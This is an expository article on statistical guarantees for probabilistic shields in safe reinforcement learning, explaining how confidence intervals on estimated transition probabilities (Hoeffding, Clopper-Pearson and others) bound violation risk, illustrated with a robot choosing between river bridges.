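# Statistical guarantees for reinforcement-learning shields built on estimated transition probabilities

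## Shields, Markov decision processes and models estimated from data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This procedure does not prevent the agent from trying harmful actions during training, and a fully trained agent may still choose one if it brings more reward. A shield restricts the agent's actions at run time so that its behaviour meets a safety specification with a required probability.

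To build a shield, a designer needs the probability that each action leads to an unsafe outcome. Exact probabilities are rarely available outside textbooks and games, so designers usually estimate them from a finite number of observations, and the estimates may be wrong. The shield's guarantees about the real environment are therefore statistical, and their strength depends on assumptions about the model, the data and the rule for blocking actions.

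### Markov decision processes and the bridge example

The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s,a,s′) that taking a in s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. When the drone chooses to fly north, a south-west wind may carry it diagonally into a building.

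A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be a table with one action per state, but it can also randomise and take the history into account. An agent that follows a policy produces a run, an alternating sequence of states and actions. Once the policy is fixed, only chance affects the run, so a property of the run, such as ending in a crash, has a well-defined probability.

A very small MDP will serve as the running example. A robot stands on one bank of a river and can cross by a narrow bridge or a wide one. Each crossing either succeeds or ends in a fall, which makes four transitions in all:

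| Action | Robot reaches the far bank | Robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bridge | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Wide bridge | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The designers set a violation limit of p = 0.10, which is the largest acceptable probability that one run violates the safety specification. Both bridges are acceptable under the true probabilities, but the designers do not know those probabilities. For the narrow bridge, they have only a record of 100 trials with 5 falls.

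### Safety specifications

Under the simplest kind of specification, a run is safe if it never enters any of a given set of unsafe states. The bridge example is of this kind, with the river as the unsafe state. A reach-avoid specification also requires the agent to reach a target, so a robot that never set out would satisfy the avoid specification but fail the reach-avoid one. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe their reach-avoid specification as "not unsafe until target".

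Richer rules need a language that can describe time, such as linear temporal logic, which has operators like "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Its safety fragment contains the formulas whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, gives two examples: the level of a water tank never falls below one litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. "The robot eventually reaches the far bank" is outside the fragment, because no finite wait proves that the robot will never arrive. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, since any violation can be detected at the deadline.

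The valve's current position is not enough to determine whether closing it now would break the valve rule. A finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each observation, can keep track of as much of the past as the rule requires. Here its states could be "closed", "open for one second", "open for two", "open long enough" and "violated". The designer combines the automaton and the MDP into a product model, whose states are pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, and marks every pair containing "violated" as unsafe. The valve rule then becomes an avoid specification on this larger model. Because the automaton is deterministic, the transition probabilities carry over from the original MDP, so the larger model has no additional unknown probabilities to estimate.

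### What a probabilistic shield computes

Once the specification has the avoid form, one quantity does most of the work: the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from a given state. Call it risk(s). It equals 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

risk(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · risk(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states, and if there are several solutions, the smallest is the correct one. Without the minimum, the sum gives the risk of taking action a and then acting as safely as possible. For the narrow bridge, this risk is 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0 = 0.05.

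Value iteration, the standard way to solve the equation, starts from 0 in every safe state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. The values approach the true risk from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses variants that return an upper bound within a chosen tolerance. Many shields count only the violations within a horizon of h steps because, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, even a tiny risk that recurs at every step leads to a violation with probability one over unlimited time.

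The shield compares each action's risk with a limit and blocks the actions that fail the comparison. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions in advance, or replace a blocked action after the agent chooses it. Shields use different rules for the comparison, and some common ones let the risk of a whole run exceed the limit, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. For a single crossing, the simplest rule is enough, which is to allow an action if its risk is at most p.

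The equation does not include rewards. A shield needs only the part of the MDP that affects safety, and that part can be very small. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), who introduced probabilistic shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, describe a taxi that picks up passengers in traffic. A full model has to record which passengers are still waiting, so each pick-up point doubles the number of states. The risk of a collision does not depend on who is waiting, so the shield can ignore this information. In their experiments, the safety-relevant fragments were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models.

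A designer can validly leave out a feature only if the states this merges carry the same safety labels, permit the same actions, and lead to each group of merged states with the same probabilities (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). For example, the model can omit the colour of a robot's cargo, but it must include the weight if the robot falls more often when heavily loaded. Leaving out features also reduces the number of samples needed, since fewer distributions remain to estimate.

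### From known models to learned ones

Alshiekh and colleagues built shields that account for every possible outcome, however unlikely, so they needed no probabilities. In their example, a 100-litre tank has an inflow valve that must stay open for three seconds once it opens. Up to two litres a second may flow in, and possibly nothing flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. In many environments this standard would block nearly every action. A drone, for example, can never completely rule out a collision with an erratic aircraft.

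Jansen and colleagues instead accepted a small risk, which made their shield depend on transition probabilities. They wrote that the validity of the results depends only on the quality of the model. To build the model, they counted how often an opponent, such as a ghost in the game Pac-Man, took each path, converted the counts into probabilities, and computed the shield as if these were exact. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall point out that this shield gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy. Their own shield guarantees that every policy it permits keeps the violation probability within the limit, both during and after training, but the proof assumes that the safety-relevant probabilities are known exactly.

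Three papers from 2026 drop that assumption: the one by Galesloot and colleagues; the one by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues; and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues. Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian had already dropped it in 2025 with a shield for interval-valued probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues describe that shield as sound but overly conservative.

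### Point estimates, interval MDPs and robust MDPs

A point estimate replaces each unknown probability with a single number. The most common one, the maximum-likelihood estimate, divides the number of times that action a in state s led to s′ by the sample count N(s,a), the number of times action a was tried in state s. For the narrow bridge this gives 5/100 = 0.05. A point-estimate shield is one computed as if such estimates were exact.

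The estimate of 0.05 is exactly right partly by luck. With a true fall probability of 0.05, 100 trials produce exactly five falls only about 18% of the time. Estimates from smaller samples vary much more. In ten trials, the robot has about a 9% chance of falling twice or more. If it does, the point estimate is at least 0.20, and the shield blocks a bridge that is well within the limit. This error deprives the agent of a useful route but does not endanger the robot.

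A lucky sample can endanger the robot when the bridge is unsafe. Suppose rotted planks raise the narrow bridge's true fall probability to 0.15, above the limit. Ten trials will still show at most one fall about 54% of the time, giving a point estimate of 0.10 or lower, and the shield will then let the robot cross. With 100 trials, this error happens about 10% of the time. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, point-estimate shields frequently missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes.

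An estimate of 0.05 does not show how much data it is based on. One fall in 20 trials gives the same estimate as 50 falls in 1,000. Smoothing does not solve this problem. Brorholt and colleagues test a point estimate with a prior weight, which in their settings amounts to adding nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome. Applied to the bridge record, this gives (5 + 9)/(100 + 18), or about 0.12, and the shield would block the narrow bridge. The smoothed estimate is cautious here because of the choice of prior, and it still has no margin of error.

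The alternative is to keep the margin of error in the model. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, by Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. More tosses would narrow that range by reducing uncertainty about the bias, but the outcome of each toss would remain just as random.

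An interval MDP applies this to every transition, so the designer knows only a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. The bounds usually come from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. The probabilities for one state-action pair must still add up to one, so in the bridge example a higher chance of falling always means a lower chance of reaching the far bank. Brorholt and colleagues give a case in which an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, while the application tolerates 20%. A shield that guards against the worst case blocks the action, while one that assumes the lower bound is the true probability allows it.

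A robust MDP has a set of possible distributions for each state-action pair. The most common kind is the interval MDP, which defines the set with a separate interval for each transition probability. Other robust MDPs define it differently, for instance as every distribution within a certain total distance of the point estimate. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues describe a robust MDP as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary adversary then picks a distribution from the set. The adversary's options for one state-action pair do not depend on its picks for any other. Without that independence, finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general.

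Worst-case risk is the violation probability under the safest policy when every unknown probability takes its least favourable allowed value. If the true distribution lies in the set of allowed distributions for every state-action pair, the true risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, so a shield that uses the worst-case risk can err only by being too cautious. This argument does not apply to a shield that uses a point estimate.

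### Three ways of getting samples

The quality of the sets depends on the sample counts, which depend on how the designer accesses the environment. Kueffner and colleagues treat this access separately from knowledge of the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible. In the bridge example, the designer knows the graph, in which each bridge leads either to the far bank or into the river.

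A simulator that can start in any state gives the designer the most freedom, because the designer can try every action in every state as often as the computing budget allows, and simulated falls do no harm. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues work this way and draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The resulting estimates are of the simulator's transition probabilities, so they match the river's only as far as the simulator does.

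Galesloot and colleagues start from a fixed log of past runs and cannot add to it. The sample counts in a log depend on the policy that produced it. If an earlier operator sent the robot over the narrow bridge 100 times and over the wide one three times, the log contains almost no evidence about the wide bridge, even though it is safer.

In the setting of Brorholt and colleagues, the data come from the agent's own runs. Each run begins in the initial state, so the agent can sample a distant state only by first reaching it. The shield changes at intervals as the counts grow. In this setting, the five falls in the bridge record would be real falls. The sample counts also depend on the shield, since the agent seldom tries a bridge that the shield blocks.

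## The two probabilities in the guarantee

Bad luck can affect a shield built from samples in two ways. The sample may be unrepresentative, so that the shield allows a bridge it should block. Even if the model is perfect, the robot may fall from a bridge whose risk is well within the limit. The guarantee has a separate number for each. The error allowance δ is the largest acceptable probability, over the random data, that the estimated model fails to contain the true one. The violation limit p is the largest acceptable probability of a fall.

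### The formal statement

Let D be the data and M the real environment, an MDP whose transition probabilities nobody knows. A shielding method takes D, p and δ, and either returns a shield or reports that it cannot find one. The guarantee is

Pr over D [ for every policy π that the shield allows, Pr(a run of π in M violates the specification) ≤ p ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the resulting shield keeps the violation probability of a run at or below p. If the method finds no shield, the agent does not run, and the condition in the brackets counts as met. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form. They write δ for the confidence level itself and set it to 0.95, which is δ = 0.05 in the notation used here.

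The outer probability is over the data, which the designers sample once, and the inner probability is over the robot's run, which is new each time. Because "for every policy" is inside the outer probability, one good sample is enough for the guarantee to hold for all allowed policies at once, including the poor ones the agent tries early in training.

Guarantees of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In statistical prediction, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) uses the term for predictions that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, are right for at least a chosen share of new cases. "Probably" refers to δ, and "approximately correct" to the acceptable failures, which for a shield means p. In verification, "approximately" usually has a different meaning. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC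 Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, call a result PAC if the true value lies in an interval of width ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. A shield needs only the unfavourable end of such an interval.

An inaccurate estimate counts as an error in the sense of δ only if the true probability lies outside its interval. Ashok and colleagues give the example of an action that leads to a target or a dead end with equal probability. Five trials reach the target once and the dead end four times, so the estimates are 0.2 and 0.8 when both should be 0.5. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the margin for five trials is about 0.48, which gives lower bounds of 0 and 0.32. Both bounds are correct despite the unlucky sample. Even when a true probability lies outside its interval, the shield may still be safe, for instance because the narrow bridge is safer than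 the interval allows. The chance of an unsafe shield can therefore be well below δ.

### What p permits over many runs

The limit p applies to a single run. Heck and colleagues formalise it as a limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state from the initial state. With p = 0.05, the expected number of violations in 10,000 runs can be as high as 500, and the actual number can be higher. If every run had a violation probability of exactly 0.05, independently of the others, the total would usually fall between about 455 and 545. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one violation would pass one half at the fourteenth run.

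So the designers have to decide what counts as a run. Suppose the robot crosses the river 100 times a day and someone puts it back on the bank after each fall. If a run is one crossing, p = 0.10 permits an average of ten falls a day. If a run is a whole day, the same p permits falls on only one day in ten, which requires a fall probability of about 0.001 per crossing. Even the wide bridge, at 0.01 per crossing, would exceed that limit, because the chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings is about 63%.

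Designers who want a limit for the whole deployment can use the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 runs at or below 5%, they would set p to 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. At limits this small, δ matters far more than p.

### The combined bound

Let G be the event that the true transition probabilities all lie in the estimated model, and V the event that a new run ends in a violation. Before anyone has collected the data,

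Pr(V) = Pr(V | G) · Pr(G) + Pr(V | not G) · Pr(not G).

If G occurs, the violation probability is at most p. If it does not, the guarantee gives no limit at all, so the only safe value for Pr(V | not G) is 1. Since p is at most 1, the sum is largest when Pr(G) is as small as possible, namely 1 − δ. This gives

Pr(V) ≤ p(1 − δ) + δ = p + δ(1 − p).

With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.10 + 0.05 · 0.90 = 0.145. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies the same arithmetic to prediction sets.

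The formula treats p and δ alike, so p = 0.05 with δ = 0.10 also gives 0.145. But the two designs differ greatly over 10,000 runs with the same shield. With p = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the shield permits at most 1,000 expected violations. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, there is at least a 90% chance that it permits at most 500, and up to a 10% chance that no limit applies. A misleading sample affects every run that uses the shield, so the error does not average out over more runs. Operators might reasonably accept the larger δ if they watch the number of falls closely and can withdraw a bad shield early, but they should not if they would learn of the problem only after many falls.

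More data, or wider intervals from the same data, can reduce δ, but neither changes the risk in each run. To lower that risk, the designers have to set a smaller p, which makes the shield block more actions.

The single figure of 0.145 also does not imply the original guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about prediction: a method can reach the right success rate on average over data sets without coming close to it for most of them. Suppose 14.5% of data sets led to shields under which every run ended in a fall, and the rest led to shields under which no run did. The average probability of a fall would be 0.145, but the chance of getting a shield that exceeds the limit of 0.10 would be 14.5%, nearly three times the error allowance.

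### Very small limits

If the designers advertise p = 0.000001, one violation in a million runs, and keep δ at 0.05, the combined bound is 0.05000095. Almost all of it comes from δ, the chance of a misleading sample, so reducing p further would barely lower the bound.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the same decomposition for scientific reports on catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. The probability given a flaw is a guess here, used in place of the pessimistic value of 1. With a similar guess for the shield, that a bad model leads to a violation in only one run in a thousand, the total would still be about 51 in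 a million, far above the advertised one in a million.

A much smaller δ requires only a moderate increase in data. For a single interval of fixed width, the formula that Galesloot and colleagues use requires about four times as many samples when δ falls from 0.05 to one in a million. But δ covers only the chance that the sample is misleading. It does not cover a programming error in the shield, and Ord and colleagues consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation "not unreasonable". A claim that the chance of error is one in a million therefore needs support for the software and the modelling as well as the statistics.

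The imbalance also occurs at ordinary settings. In their Pac-Man benchmark, Galesloot and colleagues allow a 0.1 probability of a bad model and limit the risk of each action to 0.01, so the error allowance is ten times the risk limit that the shield is meant to enforce.

### Similar guarantees with different meanings

When δ = 0.05, the 95% in the guarantee describes the procedure before anyone sees the data, not the probability that the finished shield is safe. The latter would be a Bayesian credible statement. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) explain this distinction for confidence intervals in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. Once an interval has been computed, it either contains the true value or does not. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory and who answered "obviously in the negative" when he asked whether a particular computed interval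 has the stated probability of being right. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, even experienced researchers commonly mistake the confidence level for that probability.

An extreme case shows why the difference matters. Suppose both bridges have rotted and each has a fall probability of 0.15, so no shield that lets the robot cross can meet p = 0.10. For at least 95% of data sets, the method will correctly produce no shield. For the rest, it may produce one, which will be unsafe. The method still meets its guarantee, but that guarantee does not protect a designer who has one of these shields.

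To calculate a probability for the particular bridge, the designers need a prior distribution, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. The prior is an assumption about which fall probabilities were plausible before the trials. With five falls in 100 trials and a prior that treats every fall probability as equally plausible, there is about a 5% chance that the narrow bridge's fall probability exceeds the limit of 0.10. With a prior equivalent to nine imaginary falls and nine imaginary safe crossings, the chance is roughly 80%. The Bayesian result answers the designers' question, but it depends heavily on the prior when data are scarce. The PAC guarantee requires no prior and holds whatever the true probabilities are.

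A guarantee can also cover a range of environments. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, consider a drone that meets new wind conditions each day. They train a policy on some sampled environments, estimate an interval MDP for each of several others, and use these to bound the probability that the policy falls short of a stated performance in a new environment. Users can discard the worst sampled environments, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the share of environments in which the policy may fall short of it. The shield's guarantee concerns one fixed environment and allows no such exceptions. A guarantee on the average would be weaker still, because with an average violation probability of 0.10 over 20 rivers, a fall could be certain at two of them.

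The designers could also wait until training ends and test the final policy. With the policy fixed, they can sample whole runs to estimate the violation probability, a method that Kueffner and colleagues describe for processes without choices. If the violation probability were above 0.10, the chance of 29 runs without a violation would be below 5%, so only 29 clean runs are needed to support p = 0.10 at δ = 0.05. The test needs no transition graph or worst-case computation. However, it covers only the policy tested and does not prevent violations during training. Designers who test ten candidates and want to trust any that pass must divide δ among them, which raises the requirement to 51 clean runs each. A shield has to cover an unlimited number of policies, most of them untested.

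### The premises

The argument for the guarantee rests on seven premises.

1. Each confidence interval contains its true transition probability with probability at least 1 − τ, where the per-interval error τ is that interval's part of δ.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain their true values together.
3. The model omits no possible transition. A finite sample cannot establish this without further assumptions, since a very rare transition may never appear in it.
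4. Whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities, the computed worst-case risk is at least as high as the true risk.
5. The shield's rule for allowing actions turns this bound into a limit of p for the whole run. A threshold shield, which ignores risk already taken, may not do so; Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can reach states where its limit no longer holds.
6. The intervals remain valid under the way the designers gathered the data. Collecting samples until the result looks good enough can invalidate intervals meant for a fixed sample count.
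7. The environment that supplied the samples is the one in which the agent will act.

Premises 4 and 5 are mathematical, so a proof can settle them for a given method, but premises 3 and 7 are claims about the world. If a flood weakens the bridge after the trials, for example, premise 7 is false, and no choice of δ can correct for this.

If all seven premises hold, the conclusion follows in two steps, and only the first depends on chance in the sampling. First, by premises 1, 2, 3 and 6, the true transition probabilities lie in the estimated model with probability at least 1 − δ. Second, if they do, the true risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk, so the shield's rule keeps the true risk of every allowed policy at or below p in the sampled environment, which is also the deployment environment.

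## Confidence intervals for one transition probability, and transitions never observed

The first premise of the guarantee requires the interval for a transition probability P to contain P with probability at least 1 − τ, whatever the value of P. The only counts needed to calculate the interval are the number of samples, N, and the number of samples in which the transition occurred, k. For falls from the narrow bridge, N = 100 and k = 5. The bridge examples divide δ = 0.05 equally among the four transitions, so τ = 0.0125.

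The standard intervals assume that the samples are independent, that P stays the same throughout, and that N does not depend on the outcomes. The independence follows from the Markov property.

### The Hoeffding interval

The simplest interval extends the same distance η on both sides of the observed frequency k/N. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, derive η from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959 and that Hoeffding later generalised. The probability that k/N exceeds P by η or more is at most exp(−2Nη²), and the same holds for falling short of P by η or more. Allowing each of these errors a probability of τ/2 and solving for η gives the half-width

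η = √( ln(2/τ) / (2N) ).

Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many samples. A smaller τ costs much less, because it enters only through a logarithm.

For the bridge record, ln(2/0.0125) is about 5.08, so η = √(5.08/200), or about 0.16. The interval for the fall probability runs from 0 to about 0.21. Its upper end is about twice the violation limit of 0.10, so the shield blocks the bridge even though its observed fall rate is half the limit. If falls stay at 5% of trials, η has to drop below 0.05, which takes 1,016 trials.

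The interval is this wide because η does not depend on k. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so its margin must be wide enough for the most variable ones. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when P is one half. At P = 0.05 it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of that. The observed fall frequency in 100 trials then has a standard deviation of about 0.022, and Hoeffding's margin is more than seven standard deviations, compared with about three for a fair coin. Unsafe outcomes are usually rare, at least for actions a shield should allow, so shields mostly work in the range where using the inequality wastes the most data. Galesloot and colleagues use it for its simplicity and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

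### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count k. To find the upper end, imagine raising the fall probability step by step. Five or fewer falls in 100 trials become less and less likely, and the upper end is the value at which their probability has dropped to τ/2. The lower end is the value at which five or more falls have a probability of τ/2. Both ends have a closed form:

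lower end = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k), or 1 if k = N.

Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, the value below which a share q of the distribution lies. Standard statistical software computes it. Here the beta distribution is only a way to sum binomial probabilities, not a prior as it often is in Bayesian statistics.

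For 5 falls in 100 trials, the interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.132, so the shield still blocks the bridge. With 11 falls in 220 trials, which is also 5%, the upper end is just below 0.10 and the shield would allow the bridge. Hoeffding's interval would require more than four times as many trials at the same rate. But 220 trials are enough only if no more than 11 of them end in a fall. If the true fall probability is exactly 0.05, the chance of that is only about 58%, so designers who can run only one round of trials should plan a larger one.

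The gap is widest when an outcome never occurs. With k = 0, the Clopper-Pearson upper end is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), or roughly ln(2/τ)/N,

which shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while Hoeffding's half-width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. To show that a fall probability is below 0.001 from trials without any falls, Clopper-Pearson needs 5,073 trials and Hoeffding about 2.5 million.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compare the methods at an observed frequency of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality does best. Clopper-Pearson needed fewer samples even there, although its advantage was smaller for smaller τ. They also warn that the common name for the Clopper-Pearson interval, the "exact" interval, is slightly misleading. Because k is a whole number, the interval usually contains P with probability somewhat above 1 − τ, so it is still a little wider than necessary.

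### Bernstein-type intervals and common approximations

Bernstein's inequality, and Bennett's slightly tighter version, take the variance into account. The variance of a fall depends on the unknown P, however, so the designers must either bound it or estimate it. The only bound that holds for every P is 0.25, and Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that Bennett's inequality is then always worse than Hoeffding's. Newer versions estimate the variance from the sample. A standard one has the half-width

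√( 2V ln(4/τ) / N ) + 7 ln(4/τ) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. The first term is small for rare outcomes. The second allows for error in V and dominates in small samples. For the bridge record, the half-width is about 0.21, which is worse than Hoeffding's 0.16. At a fall rate of 5%, this interval becomes the narrower of the two only after about 250 trials.

| Interval (τ = 0.0125) | Upper end after 5 falls in 100 trials | Trials needed for an upper end below 0.10, at 5% falls | Upper end after 0 falls in 1,000 trials |
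|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.21 | 1,016 | 0.050 |
| Bernstein, estimated variance | 0.26 | about 650 | 0.013 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.13 | about 220 | 0.005 |

Bernstein-type intervals are useful for quantities that take many values, such as rewards, to which Clopper-Pearson does not apply. A transition either occurs or does not, so there is little reason to use them for transition probabilities.

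Some popular intervals are narrower still, but do not satisfy the premise. The half-width of the textbook Wald interval is the estimated standard deviation times a constant from the normal distribution. If the robot crosses ten times without a fall, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval contains only the value 0. A shield that relied on this interval would treat the bridge as perfectly safe, even though a fall may still be possible. Budde and colleagues classify the Wald interval and several relatives as unsound. Many of these intervals contain P with the stated probability only on average over all values of P, while the guarantee requires that probability at every value.

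In their survey, Meggendorfer and colleagues list the Wilson score interval with continuity correction as meeting the requirement at every P. Budde and colleagues list it as unsound in theirs, because at high confidence levels it contains P slightly less often than it should when P is near 0 or 1. A shield with many transitions needs very high confidence for each of them, and small probabilities matter most, so Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson for their shields.

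### Hoeffding's half-width around a smoothed estimate

Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between P and the observed frequency k/N. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's half-width but put a different estimate at the centre, as Suilen, Simão and colleagues, in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), had done before them. The estimate comes from a Dirichlet prior, the extension of the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With m possible next states and the same prior parameter α for each, it is

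(k + α − 1) / (N + m(α − 1)).

This is the frequency that would result if each next state had occurred α − 1 additional times. With α = 1 it equals k/N, but Galesloot and colleagues use values from 2 to 10 in their experiments. Larger values pull the estimate away from k/N and towards 1/m, by a distance of

m(α − 1) / (N + m(α − 1)) · |1/m − k/N|.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the shift in an interval's centre caused by smoothing. It therefore does not establish the claim by Galesloot and colleagues that the interval model contains the true probabilities with at least the required probability.

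The shift makes the estimate more cautious when the unsafe outcome is rare. With α = 10, the smoothed estimate for the bridge record is about 0.12, as before, and the upper end of the interval rises from 0.21 to 0.28.

For a frequent unsafe outcome, the shift instead lowers the estimate. Suppose a rotten bridge drops the robot 90% of the time, and the model distinguishes three places where it may land safely, so that m = 4. In 50 trials, a typical sample has 45 falls. With α = 10, the estimate is 54/86, or about 0.63. Hoeffding's half-width at τ = 0.0125 is about 0.23, so the interval's upper end is 0.85, below the true value of 0.90. The interval reaches 0.90 only if all 50 trials end in a fall, which happens about 0.5% of the time. It therefore misses the true value about 99.5% of the time, although it should do so at most 1.25% of the time.

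A shield with p = 0.10 would still block this bridge. But the guarantee requires every interval in the model to be correct, and an upper end that is too low also lowers the computed risk of every earlier state from which the robot can reach the bridge. The problem mainly affects small samples, because the shift shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while η shrinks more slowly. The designers can easily fix it by centring the interval on k/N or by adding the shift, which they can calculate from the data, to the half-width.

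### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues also propose an interval that gives up the PAC guarantee in exchange for flexibility. It starts from a prior interval and moves as data arrive. Let L and U be the current ends, and let the strength n be the number of earlier samples that the current interval counts for. After N new samples, of which k show the transition, the ends become

new L = (nL + k) / (n + N) and new U = (nU + k) / (n + N).

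Each end of the updated interval is a weighted average of its old value and the new frequency. The method keeps a low and a high value for n. It uses the high value, which gives the old interval more weight, if the new data agree with the current intervals, and the low value if they conflict. The data conflict with the upper ends if some next state occurred more often than its current upper end allows, and with the lower ends if some next state occurred less often than its current lower end allows. Both values of n then grow by N.

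In their experiments, Suilen and colleagues start with the interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10. The bridge record agrees with this prior, and the updated interval is 5.001/110 to 14.999/110, or about 0.045 to 0.136.

Linearly updating intervals can move and widen again, so the method can recover from a misleading early sample. If the environment does not change, they converge to the true probabilities. Suilen and colleagues compared them with Hoeffding intervals, the wider intervals of a learning algorithm called UCRL2, and smoothed point estimates, using six environments that included a simplified aircraft-avoidance task and a slippery grid. In every environment, linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy. Policies from all three interval methods usually performed at least as well as their models predicted, whereas point estimates tended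 to overestimate performance.

Meggendorfer and colleagues note that linearly updating intervals preclude PAC guarantees. The reason is that these intervals narrow too fast. After one batch of N samples that agrees with the prior, the interval is about 10/(N + 10) wide, so its width shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The random error in the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so with enough data the interval becomes far narrower than the error it should cover. If the true fall probability is 0.05, the interval contains it for about 62% of samples of 100 trials, but for only about 18% of samples of 10,000. For about a third of the larger samples, the true value lies above the interval, which is dangerous for a shield because even the upper bound understates the probability of a fall.

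Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals also lose their guarantee if the probabilities change during sampling. Suilen and colleagues tested the methods under such a change, using a chain of 30 states. One action moves the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third has even odds. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. They left out the Hoeffding intervals because a PAC guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes. Of the remaining methods, only linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the swap.

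Adapting quickly required a cap on the strengths, so that old data could not outweigh new data. Suilen and colleagues tried caps of 20 and 30, caps of 200 and 300, and no cap, and the method adapted faster with lower caps. Suppose the robot falls 50 times in 1,000 bridge crossings. A flood then raises the fall probability to 0.15, and the robot falls 15 times in the next 100 crossings. Without a cap, the new interval runs from 0.059 to 0.068, and the shield still allows the bridge. With caps of 20 and 30, it runs from 0.133 to 0.135, and the shield correctly blocks the bridge. However, the capped interval still misses the true value of 0.15, and it is much narrower than 100 crossings can justify.

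### Transitions that never appear in the sample

Confidence intervals for the listed transitions do not account for a transition missing from the list. Suppose the narrow bridge can also collapse, with a probability of 0.001 per crossing, and the designers have not thought of this. There is about a 90% chance that no collapse occurs in 100 trials. *Persistent-Transient Policy Evaluation for Markov Chains via Minimal Peripheral Quotients* (2026) generalizes this problem by comparing two environments that differ in a single transition, which is impossible in the first and has a small probability q in the second. In the second environment, the transition stays unseen in K samples with probability (1 − q)^K, and the data are then compatible with both environments.

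More samples make it less likely that a possible transition goes unobserved, but never rule it out. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for an unobserved transition, 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), is positive for every sample size N. As Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues point out, the interval therefore cannot prove that a transition is absent.

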